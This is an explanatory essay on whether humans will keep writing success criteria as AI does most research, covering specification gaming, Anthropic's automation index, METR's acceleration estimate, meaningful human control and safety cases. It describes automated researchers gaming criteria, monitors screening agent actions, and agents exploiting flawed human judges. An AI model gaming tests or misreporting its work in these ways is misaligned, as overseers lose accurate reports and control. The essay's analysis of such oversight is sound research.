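# Is writing success criteria a durable human role once AI does most research?

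## What writing success criteria involves and how much research AI now does

In research, a success criterion is a statement of what a result must achieve to count as a success. A drug trial has one before the first patient takes a pill, and engineering contracts include them too. Until a few years ago, people wrote the criteria and did all the other research work. That has changed, most of all in AI research, where companies now hand much of the work to automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results with little human help. Many researchers expect people to keep one job, saying what counts as success. Others expect AI to take that job too, or expect people to keep it but have little say over where research goes.

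### One project in seven steps

Suppose a team at an AI company sets out to "make this model less sycophantic". Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, such as dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects or praising a bad business plan. The instruction gives the team an aim but no definition of success, so two people who support the aim could disagree about whether almost any particular result achieves it. To get from the aim to a finished piece of research, somebody has to do the following.

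1. Choose the question. Sycophancy gets this month's computing budget, ahead of, say, the model's weak arithmetic.
2. Write the criteria, so that a result can meet them or miss them.
3. Propose a method: new training examples, perhaps, or a different reward during training.
4. Run it.
5. Interpret the result. The new model disagrees with users more often, but is it less sycophantic or only ruder?
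6. Accept or reject the work.
7. Revise the criteria, if the result has exposed something wrong with them.

A first draft of a success criterion might read: when a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason, the model keeps its answer at least 95% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions falls by no more than one percentage point. The main quantity here, the share of correct answers that survive an objection, is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the team's actual aim. To apply the criterion, the team also needs an acceptance test, a procedure that takes a piece of work and returns pass, fail or a score. A short script could test the first half of the criterion by asking the model 1,000 questions, replying "I think that's wrong" to every correct answer, and counting how often the model changes its answer.

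If the model gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right at first, it can give way on 40 of them and still pass. Teaching it to weigh objections on their merits could achieve this, but teaching it never to change its mind is much easier. The script challenges only the correct answers, so a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score, even though it is useless to a user who points out a real mistake in one of the other 200. Meeting the letter of a criterion while missing its aim is called specification gaming (many sources call it reward hacking), and automated researchers have done it in experiments.

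The usual defence is a held-out test, which the researcher, human or AI, never sees or optimises against while working. A second team could write conversations in which the user is right as often as wrong, and keep them on a separate machine until the end. This would catch the stubborn model but not a failure that neither team had thought of, which is why the list includes revising the criteria.

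Success criteria are hard to write for some aims. Giving honest feedback on a user's poem is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Making a program run faster without changing its output is among the least fuzzy research tasks, and most of the impressive figures about AI research come from tasks like this.

Drafting criteria means composing them, while ratifying means approving or rejecting a draft that another person or an AI wrote. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ten candidate tests of sycophancy and approves one has ratified a criterion but not drafted it.

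### Who does each step now

AI has taken over running experiments more completely than any other step of research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. At each model release, Anthropic also gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic concedes that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the figure of 52. In every run, someone had set the goal and the metric before Claude began.

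AI now also proposes methods, at least where the score is clear. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

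AI agents did less well on a test from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), asks agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models have never seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. At best, the agents achieved 15% of its performance gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These results are early and based on a comparison with only one paper. Still, the agents' target here was also a number, so a measurable target does not by itself make research easy for AI.

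There is little evidence on how well AI interprets results. Anthropic says people are, for now, better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Both are part of research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and next steps are worth pursuing. In the company's own comparison of next steps, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time at moments picked because the researcher had gone astray, but only about 20% of the time where the researcher's move was already strong.

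Accepting or rejecting code is already partly automated. Claude reviews each proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it goes in, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People also review code, but so slowly that they have become the bottleneck.

Choosing the question remains mostly human. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, for both engineering and research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested current models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and held the output to the standard they expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That average also covers tasks like graphic design, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of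 the research plans.

Anthropic gives no separate figure for writing or revising criteria. Both of its showcase results started from a score that people had written, which shows that people did the job but not whether Claude could have done it.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the division of labour between people and AI across all its research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. The index of AI's share of the work uses a scale from Epoch AI. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* had already proposed tracking the automation of AI research task by task, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does.

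The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5 (full autonomy). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic applied it. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude model assigned the levels.

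By that measure Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, against less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work stood at collaboration or higher. None of it was fully autonomous. (The Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, which makes the climb a month shorter.)

Claude's part in the rating is a weakness, because a model's estimate of how much of the work a model did needs an outside check. Owen and Bye warn about such claims in the subtitle of their piece on automated research, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor these metrics among other things. Until they report, the direction of change is more credible than the exact figure of 26%.

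At AL4, the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. In the sycophancy project, a researcher would write the prompt, Claude would find a method, run it and write up the results, and the researcher would review them. The prompt might include the 95% criterion and the script, or it might say only "make this model less sycophantic", in which case Claude would also have to write the criterion by deciding what counts as less sycophantic. Both cases fit the description of AL4, so we can't tell from the 26% figure for work that AI "leads" how often people still write the criteria.

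Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the move from "collaborates" to "leads" more broadly, as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. If that is right, some of the 26% involves choosing the question. The definition based on prompts and supervision is more specific, and it leaves at least the opening instruction to a person.

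"Supervise" can mean little human attention. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL, and an automatic system screened every action before it took effect. It blocked roughly one action in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Around 50 of those go to a human reader, IT之家 reports. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour and do not judge the quality of the research, so they are only a rough guide to how closely researchers check results.

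### METR's estimate of the speed-up

While the index measures who does the work, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how much faster the work goes as a result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in and gave it about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

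Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check it.

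The finding is about well-specified tasks, which are tasks where someone has already chosen the question and written the criteria. So METR's figure describes how fast AI is improving at work that begins at the third of the seven steps, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier real-world work. The speed-up also comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to a summary by the website Globaia, AI working entirely alone does not yet add anything major to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life".

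A doubling in the rate of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' daily work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same hardware, so the growth rates of the two factors add. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. If both factors had been growing at the same rate, and compute keeps its old pace, then doubling the total rate requires the multipliers to grow three times as fast (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). If compute accounted for a smaller share of the growth, the multipliers would need to grow about 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

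Finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra adopts, the two matter equally, and output grows with the square root of each:

rate of new multipliers ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

With experiment compute on its old path, and assuming the rate grows with the square root of effective labour, a rate 2 to 3 times higher needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she puts today's figure at perhaps 10 times, and calls it very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. None of these figures is a measurement, and her estimate depends heavily on the square root, which is a modelling choice.

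Suppose it is roughly right, and that the sycophancy project used to take ten weeks, with people spending two of them choosing the question, writing the criteria and judging the outcome. If the other eight weeks of work become ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and the work people do takes up over 70% of that time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites its own code review backlog as an example. The team now finishes about three and a half times as many projects as before. To finish ten times as many, people would have to do their part ten times faster too, or let AI do some of it.

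Some commentators expect the remaining human share to shrink soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the steep recent rise continues and that the last tasks to be automated are no harder than the first. Choosing questions and writing success criteria may well be harder.

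### What would count as control

A person can write the success criteria for a project without controlling it, so "control" needs a definition. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave an influential one in 2018, in a debate that developed around autonomous weapons. They hold that meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for AI systems in general. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

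Tracking means that the system would have behaved differently if the people had had different reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds a distinction, from later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, between proximal reasons, which are close to an action and concern it narrowly, and distal reasons, which lie further back. It warns that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails." This happened with the stubborn chatbot. The team's proximal reason was to keep the model from giving way on more than 5% of its correct answers, and the model met that limit. Their distal reason was that users should get honest answers, and the model failed to track it. A success criterion puts a proximal reason into writing, and whether it also captures the distal one depends on how good the criterion is.

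Tracing can fail even when tracking holds. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes the 2018 paper's claim that systems no human being understands and endorses are outside meaningful control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". If Claude delivered a model that really was less sycophantic, but by a method nobody on the team could follow, the team would have the result it wanted. On this account, though, the team would not have controlled how that result was achieved, and nobody on it would be in a position to answer for side effects.

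The original theory was designed for objects with clear boundaries, such as a drone or a tank. Research is less clearly bounded, and part of the reason to control it is to know whether its results are true. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) therefore adapts the theory's two conditions and calls the outcome epistemic control. In this version, the tracing condition fails if researchers cannot understand, by the standards of their discipline, how the behaviour they are studying unfolds. That is a demanding requirement for someone whose only contribution was to write the test.

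### Three meanings of "durable"

The question of whether writing success criteria is a durable human role may be about whether research will keep needing people to write them. That depends on how well people do it compared with AI, so the answer can change with each new model. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes making such questions precise by considering how far output would fall without people. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. A much earlier milestone, which she calls adequacy, comes when the loss first drops below 100%, meaning AI can make some progress alone. The same test could apply to a single step of the sycophancy project: AI would write the criteria, people would keep doing everything else, and the test would measure how much worse the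 finished model is.

They may instead be asking whether the job gives people control. A company could require a human signature on every criterion for decades, even if the signers could not tell a good draft from a bad one. Economists would say that the signers have formal authority, the right to decide, but lack real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Research might still need them, if only because a regulator required their signatures. Tracking and tracing are tests of control, and a high score for Claude on a research benchmark does not show whether a given arrangement passes them.

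Or they may mean that people should keep the job whatever AI can do. Many citizens would object to replacing juries with software even if it made fewer mistakes, because they think a person should be accountable to other people for a conviction. Someone could take the same view of the sycophancy project. How far a chatbot should defer to its users depends partly on how they want it to treat them, and proof that Claude writes better tests than the team would not settle who gets to decide that.

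## The case that people will keep writing the criteria

The oldest argument that people will keep this job comes from economics and predates automated researchers. *AI leads to reward function engineering* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) described recent advances in AI as a drop in the cost of prediction. Prediction here means any use of data you have to generate data you don't have, which includes recognising a face in a photograph. As prediction gets cheaper, people use it to make more decisions, and this raises the value of judgment, the other thing a decision needs. The paper defines judgment narrowly, as working out how good or bad each outcome of an action would be.

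### Judgment and reward function engineering

Suppose a credit card network's AI estimates a 5% chance of fraud on a $400 purchase. Declining the purchase saves $20 on average but has a 95% chance of turning away an honest customer. The network should approve the purchase if turning away an honest customer costs it more than about $21 in goodwill. The fraud prediction does not measure the value of that goodwill. The economists concede that an AI could work out the most profitable trade-off from customer data, but somebody would first have to specify which measure of profit to use.

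They named this work reward function engineering, after the reward function, the formula that scores an AI's performance during training. Sometimes people do it in advance, as when engineers set the rewards for a self-driving car. When there are too many possible outcomes to value in advance, a person waits for the prediction and then assesses the payoff. Writing a success criterion is work done in advance. When the sycophancy team asks for 95% firmness and allows a one-point loss of accuracy, it is stating how much accuracy it would give up for firmness.

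The economists' example of getting this wrong is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the course. They argued that people will stay central to decisions as long as the goal an organisation gives its AI differs from what the organisation really wants and can't easily measure. They predicted "a great flourishing of demand for human judgment", but thought it was too early to say whether people would do more decision-making work overall.

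*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) turns the argument into a model with two actions, one safe and one risky. In a version with invented numbers, the sycophancy team can keep its old chatbot, which is worth 0, or release the new one. The new one is equally likely to correct users bluntly or gently, and the team can't yet tell which. The team also hasn't worked out how much good either manner would do. For each manner, a release is worth either +10 or −14, and both values are equally likely until someone thinks it through. The team learns which manner the chatbot has through prediction, and what each manner is worth through judgment.

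| Expected value to the team | Without prediction | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without judgment | 0 | 0 |
| With judgment | 2.5 | 5 |

Without judgment, a release is worth −2 on average whichever manner the chatbot has, so the team keeps the old one and gains nothing from the prediction. With judgment alone, the team releases only if both manners are worth +10, which happens a quarter of the time. With both judgment and prediction, it releases whenever the chatbot's actual manner is worth +10, which happens half the time. Perfect prediction doubles the value of judgment. If the prediction is available a fraction *e* of the time, judgment is worth 2.5 + 2.5*e*, so it becomes more valuable as the AI improves.

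Judgment also takes time in the published model, which complicates the result. If working out the payoffs takes too long, nobody does it, and the prediction goes unused. If it is very quick, people work out several payoffs even without a prediction, and better judgment then makes prediction less valuable.

The bigger qualification is that the economists assume in their model that only people can judge. Their reason was that in 2019 an AI had no way to work out what a person values, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. But they also point out in the same chapter that when people use their judgment more, others get more chances to study it and program it into a machine. For example, a bank could use records of 100,000 decisions by its fraud staff to estimate how much the staff think an honest customer's goodwill is worth. So the demand for judgment that the economists predict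 would also produce the data for automating it.

Their more recent work divides judgment in two. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given situation, and opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be improved. Suppose a person spots a further improvement with probability γ, each improvement is worth *M*, and work stops the first time the person fails to spot one. The expected value *V* of the whole process satisfies *V* = γ(*M* + *V*), which gives

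*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ)

Someone with γ = 0.5 produces *M* in total, and someone with γ = 0.8 produces 4*M*. A tool that doubles *M* also doubles the gap between them, so better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment. They also raise the value of payoff judgment, unless they lead people to cut their own effort so much that results get worse.

Choosing a research question, or noticing that a criterion needs revising, looks like opportunity judgment. Deciding in advance what a result is worth is closer to payoff judgment. The economists' firmest result therefore favours people who choose questions and revise criteria more than people who first draft the criteria.

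The 2025 model also gives a reason to doubt that better AI will lead to full automation. In the model, automation requires someone to set the judgment before the work begins, so the system misses some opportunities that a person would have spotted. If it spots 90% as many as a person with γ = 0.8, its γ is 0.72 and it produces about 2.6*M* instead of 4*M*. The value falls by more than a third because each missed opportunity ends the process. Better tools also make the person more productive, which can make full automation less attractive.

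This conclusion depends on how the economists define the machine's judgment. In their model, it can match but never exceed a person's, and better tools don't change it. They cite the telephone, where AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate call switching. But an AI agent, unlike a telephone switch, can sometimes revise its own goals halfway through a job. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object to models that treat human judgment as the lasting complement to AI, arguing that agents that plan and learn on their own increasingly acquire the judgment these models reserve for people.

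### Few people directing many agents

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" in which people state the intent, machines execute it, and people verify the output and underwrite it, meaning they accept liability if it goes wrong. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise describes the future scientist as a principal who underwrites the actions of AI delegates.

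Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take years. In mathematics, software can check a proof line by line. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to become popular produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds. If checking takes so little work, a few people can direct many agents by saying what they want and rejecting whatever falls short.

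The number of agents one person can direct depends on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and each project needs one hour to write the criteria and one hour to check the result. She can direct 20 projects a week. If checking takes nine hours, she can direct only four, however fast the agents are. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automating work to keep falling, while the cost of verifying it can fall only so far because verification takes human time. As a result, they expect agents to be able to do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check, and competition to push firms into using it unchecked. The leverage argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose results are quick to check, which are also the tasks where automated researchers have had their best results.

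Sean Grove, who then worked on alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the first half of the sandwich. In a talk to software engineers, *The New Code* (Grove, 2025), he estimated that code makes up only 10–20% of the value a programmer produces. The rest is what he calls structured communication: finding out what users need, setting goals, agreeing on a plan with colleagues, and checking whether the program did what it was for. In his view, that communication becomes the bottleneck as models take over the coding, and the scarce skill is writing specifications that fully capture what people intend and value. He complained that programmers who work with AI keep the generated code and throw away the prompt, when they should do the reverse. He compared this to shredding a program's source code and keeping the compiled version, from which nobody can recover the author's intent.

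His model of a good specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each clause has an identifier that leads to a separate file of difficult prompts, which a model has to answer in a way that respects the clause. The specification thus contains its own success criteria. It can also be used in training, through a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The model being trained answers thousands of hard prompts, a second model scores each answer against the policy people wrote, and the training process reinforces answers that score well.

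Grove used sycophancy as his case study. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it praised a user for complaining about its flattery. The Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since its first release. Grove argued that because the rule was in writing, everyone could see that the behaviour was a bug and not a product decision. OpenAI withdrew the update, but the rule had not kept the flattering model from reaching the public. A specification gives people something to point to when a model misbehaves, but it prevents the misbehaviour only if someone has turned it into a test that the bad model fails.

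Grove's 10–20% is an estimate from experience, without supporting data, and it concerns software, where users can usually say whether a program solved their problem. Researchers often can't say in advance what a good result would look like. Still, after its April experiment with Claude agents, Anthropic similarly concluded that the bottleneck in research is moving towards designing evaluations.

Neither Grove nor Catalini and colleagues show that a person has to write the precise criteria. In *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCION, a system that runs research projects with a team of specialised agents. They assign people to pose the most valuable questions, set limits on risks such as toxicity, and step in when a project needs to change direction. SCION turns the scientist's broad intent into a detailed plan with checkpoints for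 verifying each stage. The scientist therefore supplies the aim and the limits, while the software drafts many of the intermediate tests.

### Why a passed test still needs a human argument

Some research results are too dangerous to accept just because they score well. Suppose a company wants AI agents to invent a training method that produces safe, highly capable models. It could let the agents explore freely, test the resulting models, and adopt whichever method does best, without anyone needing to understand it. *Automation collapse*, an essay from the safety cases team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this would save people much less work than it seems to.

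A good score is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have scored badly, so somebody has to explain why it would have. One way is to find out what the agents did and why it should work, but then people are still checking the method. The other is to argue that the agents, their working environment and the tests would together expose an unsafe model whatever the agents did. Anyone who can make that argument has in effect designed a method for producing safe models and left AI to fill in the details. The "collapse" in the title is that a method apparently invented by AI and validated by tests turns out to be a human-written one, which needs the same scrutiny as any other.

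The essay recommends that people write a safety case, a structured argument that the set-up is safe, before they launch the agents. The argument has to deal with several known problems. A model might know of a flaw in some reasoning but be unable to show it to a human supervisor. Human judges might make consistent mistakes that agents could learn to exploit. Each step of a long piece of work might look safe when the whole is not. If a company argues that its imperfect tests are good enough because the agents don't optimise against them very hard, it would have to explain why that limit on optimisation is enough.

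Someone who can write such a case may need less automation than they planned. Suppose the agents' job includes building honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. If there is good reason to think agents would find a honeypot for every unsafe model, a simpler program that attacks the model directly might find those honeypots too. People could analyse such a program more easily, and it might work with weaker AI that is less likely to be dangerous.

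People can avoid the collapse by reading the agents' methods and arguments as well as the test results, but that is hard. In the essay's example, an agent rewords a harmless prompt repeatedly until one version makes a model misbehave. The misbehaviour is real, but the prompt may be so unlikely that the result is weak evidence about whether the model is misaligned. A reviewer has to know how the agent found the prompt to see this.

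One reader of the essay stated the point more generally, and its authors accepted it. Whatever process produces a model, people can learn about the model's safety by studying the process or by observing the result. If they only observe the result, they still need an argument for why their observations are enough. Likewise, only an argument about what the team's script left out would have revealed the problem with the chatbot that never changes its mind.

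The argument no longer applies once people trust AI to know when it is right and stop checking its work, a stage the essay sets aside. It also gives less support than it first appears to for the claim that people will keep drafting the criteria. An AI could write the safety case and a person could examine it, which the essay would count as a human check on AI's reasoning. People would still have to be convinced for good reasons, which requires understanding the tests whether or not they wrote them.

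### Human understanding and human direction

All the arguments so far weaken as AI becomes more capable or more trustworthy. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni try to make one that doesn't. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. They say people should use its answers, but that in a world that relied on it, nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

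Their premise is that one indispensable aim of science is for people, as a community, to understand the world and pass that understanding on, in pursuit of ends people have chosen. From this they derive a test with two requirements for delegating any research task to AI.

- **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
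- **Human direction.** Judgments about which questions matter, and what findings mean for human ends, must stay with people who can be held to account.

Understanding can be spread across the community, so no individual has to grasp everything. The direction of research is also shared, with the public, its institutions and the people it affects deciding its goals, priorities and uses, and researchers deciding on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

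Heidari and Mohseni give several reasons why a better AI researcher would not make these requirements obsolete. They hold that understanding is valuable in itself, however good AI becomes. It also lets people notice when a system they rely on has failed or is pursuing the wrong ends, though Heidari and Mohseni admit that this reason would weaken if someone could verify that AI was reliable and aligned. Finally, self-determination requires understanding, because a society governs itself only if its members decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

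Heidari and Mohseni argue that people would still need to decide for themselves even if a sufficiently good AI could predict what they would decide. They compare this to an election, which citizens would still need to hold even if an AI could forecast the result perfectly, because the winner's authority comes from citizens debating the choice and voting. In their view, people likewise settle what they care about partly by arguing over it, and an AI that supplied the answer would bypass that process. How convincing this is depends on the decision. Few people would demand a public debate about whether a chatbot should keep 95% or 93% of its correct answers under pressure. Heidari and Mohseni would reserve full deliberation for important matters and delegate routine choices.

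Their framework also doesn't require people to draft everything. AI may propose research questions and hypotheses, as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals, can state their reasons for accepting one, and have real authority to reject it. For example, Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft herself, but that the wording of the two-part test for what people may delegate to AI came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes.

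The most serious objection is that if fully automated research could cure a disease years sooner, people would die while scientists worked to understand the results. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century, so long as the scientific record labels the finding as verified but not yet understood. In exceptional emergencies, they would let a democratic process suspend the understanding requirement for the research itself, on condition that the suspension is public and that explaining the results afterwards gets priority. The direction requirement would stay in force. They concede that money spent on explaining results that already work can't go towards finding new ones.

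### Which sense of "durable" each argument supports

According to the economic argument, research will keep needing people for as long as they judge payoffs and spot opportunities better than AI can, though its proponents also describe how that lead might shrink. The leverage argument is also about whether people are needed. It holds that people control only the work they have the resources to check, and that someone who approves results without reading them has formal authority at most.

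"Automation collapse" supports the view that people will need to keep writing the criteria if they want to stay in control. It explains what they must understand before a passed test gives them good reason to trust the result, and its argument applies as long as they won't take an AI's word for that. It doesn't show that research will stall without people, since a company could ignore the argument and still make rapid progress.

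Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep writing the criteria, and their argument would hold even if AI wrote better criteria than any person. Because they call for people to have real authority, their argument also sets a standard for control. But they address it to universities, funders and journals, and acknowledge that AI companies are not bound by the scientific community's norms in the same way. Automated research has advanced furthest at those companies.

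## The case that the role will pass to AI or stop giving control

Some people expect AI to take over the job of writing success criteria. Others think humans may well keep the job, but that their criteria will have less and less influence on what research achieves. A rule that only humans may write criteria would preserve the job for them without making the criteria any better at steering research.

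### From setting targets to reviewing grants

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how the job could pass from people to AI in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, as does the "Automation collapse" essay. In the early stage, AI agents do fairly open-ended work, such as raising a model's score on some measure of alignment, building test environments and watching other models for misbehaviour. People set the targets and the general direction, and assemble the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own.

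Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with Claude agents fits this stage, because the score the agents worked towards came from a paper that human researchers published in 2023.

In the later stage, agents would invent scores like that one, along with the lines of research that call for them. They would also write more and more of the safety assessments, which would drift towards concepts that people don't recognise. People would evaluate the finished work, give high-level direction and decide how to allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare them to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. In the sycophancy project, the company would receive a proposal that already included a definition of sycophancy, a way to measure it and the score that counts as success. Its staff could reject the proposal or ask for changes, but they would no longer write the criteria.

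Some of the job passes to AI even in the early stage, without anyone having to decide to hand it over. An agent told to look for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Each decision helps settle what counts as a finding.

The sketch is an illustration and has no dates. Bowkis and colleagues offer it as part of a warning. They expect reviewers to miss more of the flaws in AI-made metrics than in human-made ones, and a flawed metric would spoil all the later research that optimises against it. They also give a good reason to think the transfer could stall. Human judgment is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right. They count measuring alignment among these tasks, and report minimal progress on training agents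 to do them reliably. This is a strong argument against handing the job to AI, but a company in a hurry might do it anyway.

### How written criteria become training data

People who write criteria may also be teaching AI to replace them, much as a bank's fraud staff might by leaving records of their decisions. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse, and think it applies whenever an expert scores an evaluation, corrects an AI's mistake or publishes a finding. Their model of how codified knowledge grows has two terms, which in simplified notation are

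growth of *K* = δ*KR* + β*V*

Here *K* is the stock of codified knowledge, public and private, and *R* is the time people spend on research and development. *V* is the time experts spend on work that nobody has yet reduced to a metric, such as checking an AI's output. The first term is ordinary research, which builds on existing knowledge with productivity δ. The second is extraction, and β is the rate at which digital systems capture what the experts do. β is near zero when an expert gives an opinion over lunch, and much higher when an expert types corrections into a company's software.

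The sycophancy team would leave an unusually good record, containing the aim, the first draft of the criterion, the stubborn chatbot that passed, an explanation of what the draft had missed, and the revised version. A few thousand records like that, from different projects, would be close to ideal for training a system to write criteria. OpenAI's Model Spec, with its file of hard prompts for each clause, is a public example of something similar. The records behind Anthropic's automation index suggest that AI companies already capture a lot of what their researchers do, though using such records to measure work is very different from training on them.

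Catalini and colleagues expect experts to sell their knowledge, even though withholding it could slow this down. Few experts know something that nobody else knows, so anyone who refuses to sell will lose the money to a competitor. Each expert therefore does better by selling, although experts as a group would do better if they all refused.

Catalini and colleagues list three areas where people still have an advantage, and they call all three precarious. Starting with the most vulnerable, the areas are checking AI's work, defining what it should aim for, and dealing with situations so new that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Writing success criteria is part of the second. They also worry that as people come to rely on AI to express what they want, preferences that arose in the AI's training could enter the instructions unnoticed.

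The argument has a gap, because records of past judgment help only with problems that resemble past ones, and they don't cover the first criteria written for a new kind of research. Catalini and colleagues reply that each unusual case becomes ordinary once someone solves it and records the answer. That is true of each case, but whether experts run out of unusual cases depends on how fast research produces new ones, and faster research should produce more. The records also preserve the experts' mistakes. If the sycophancy team had never noticed the stubborn chatbot, a system trained on its records would learn to write tests with the same flaw.

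Catalini and colleagues say only that some measures, such as AI tools that help people check more work and simulations in which they can practise, could extend the period in which people remain relevant. In their model the curse concerns skill, so it doesn't affect Heidari and Mohseni's argument that people should make certain decisions even if an AI could predict what they would decide.

### "Make a better version of yourself"

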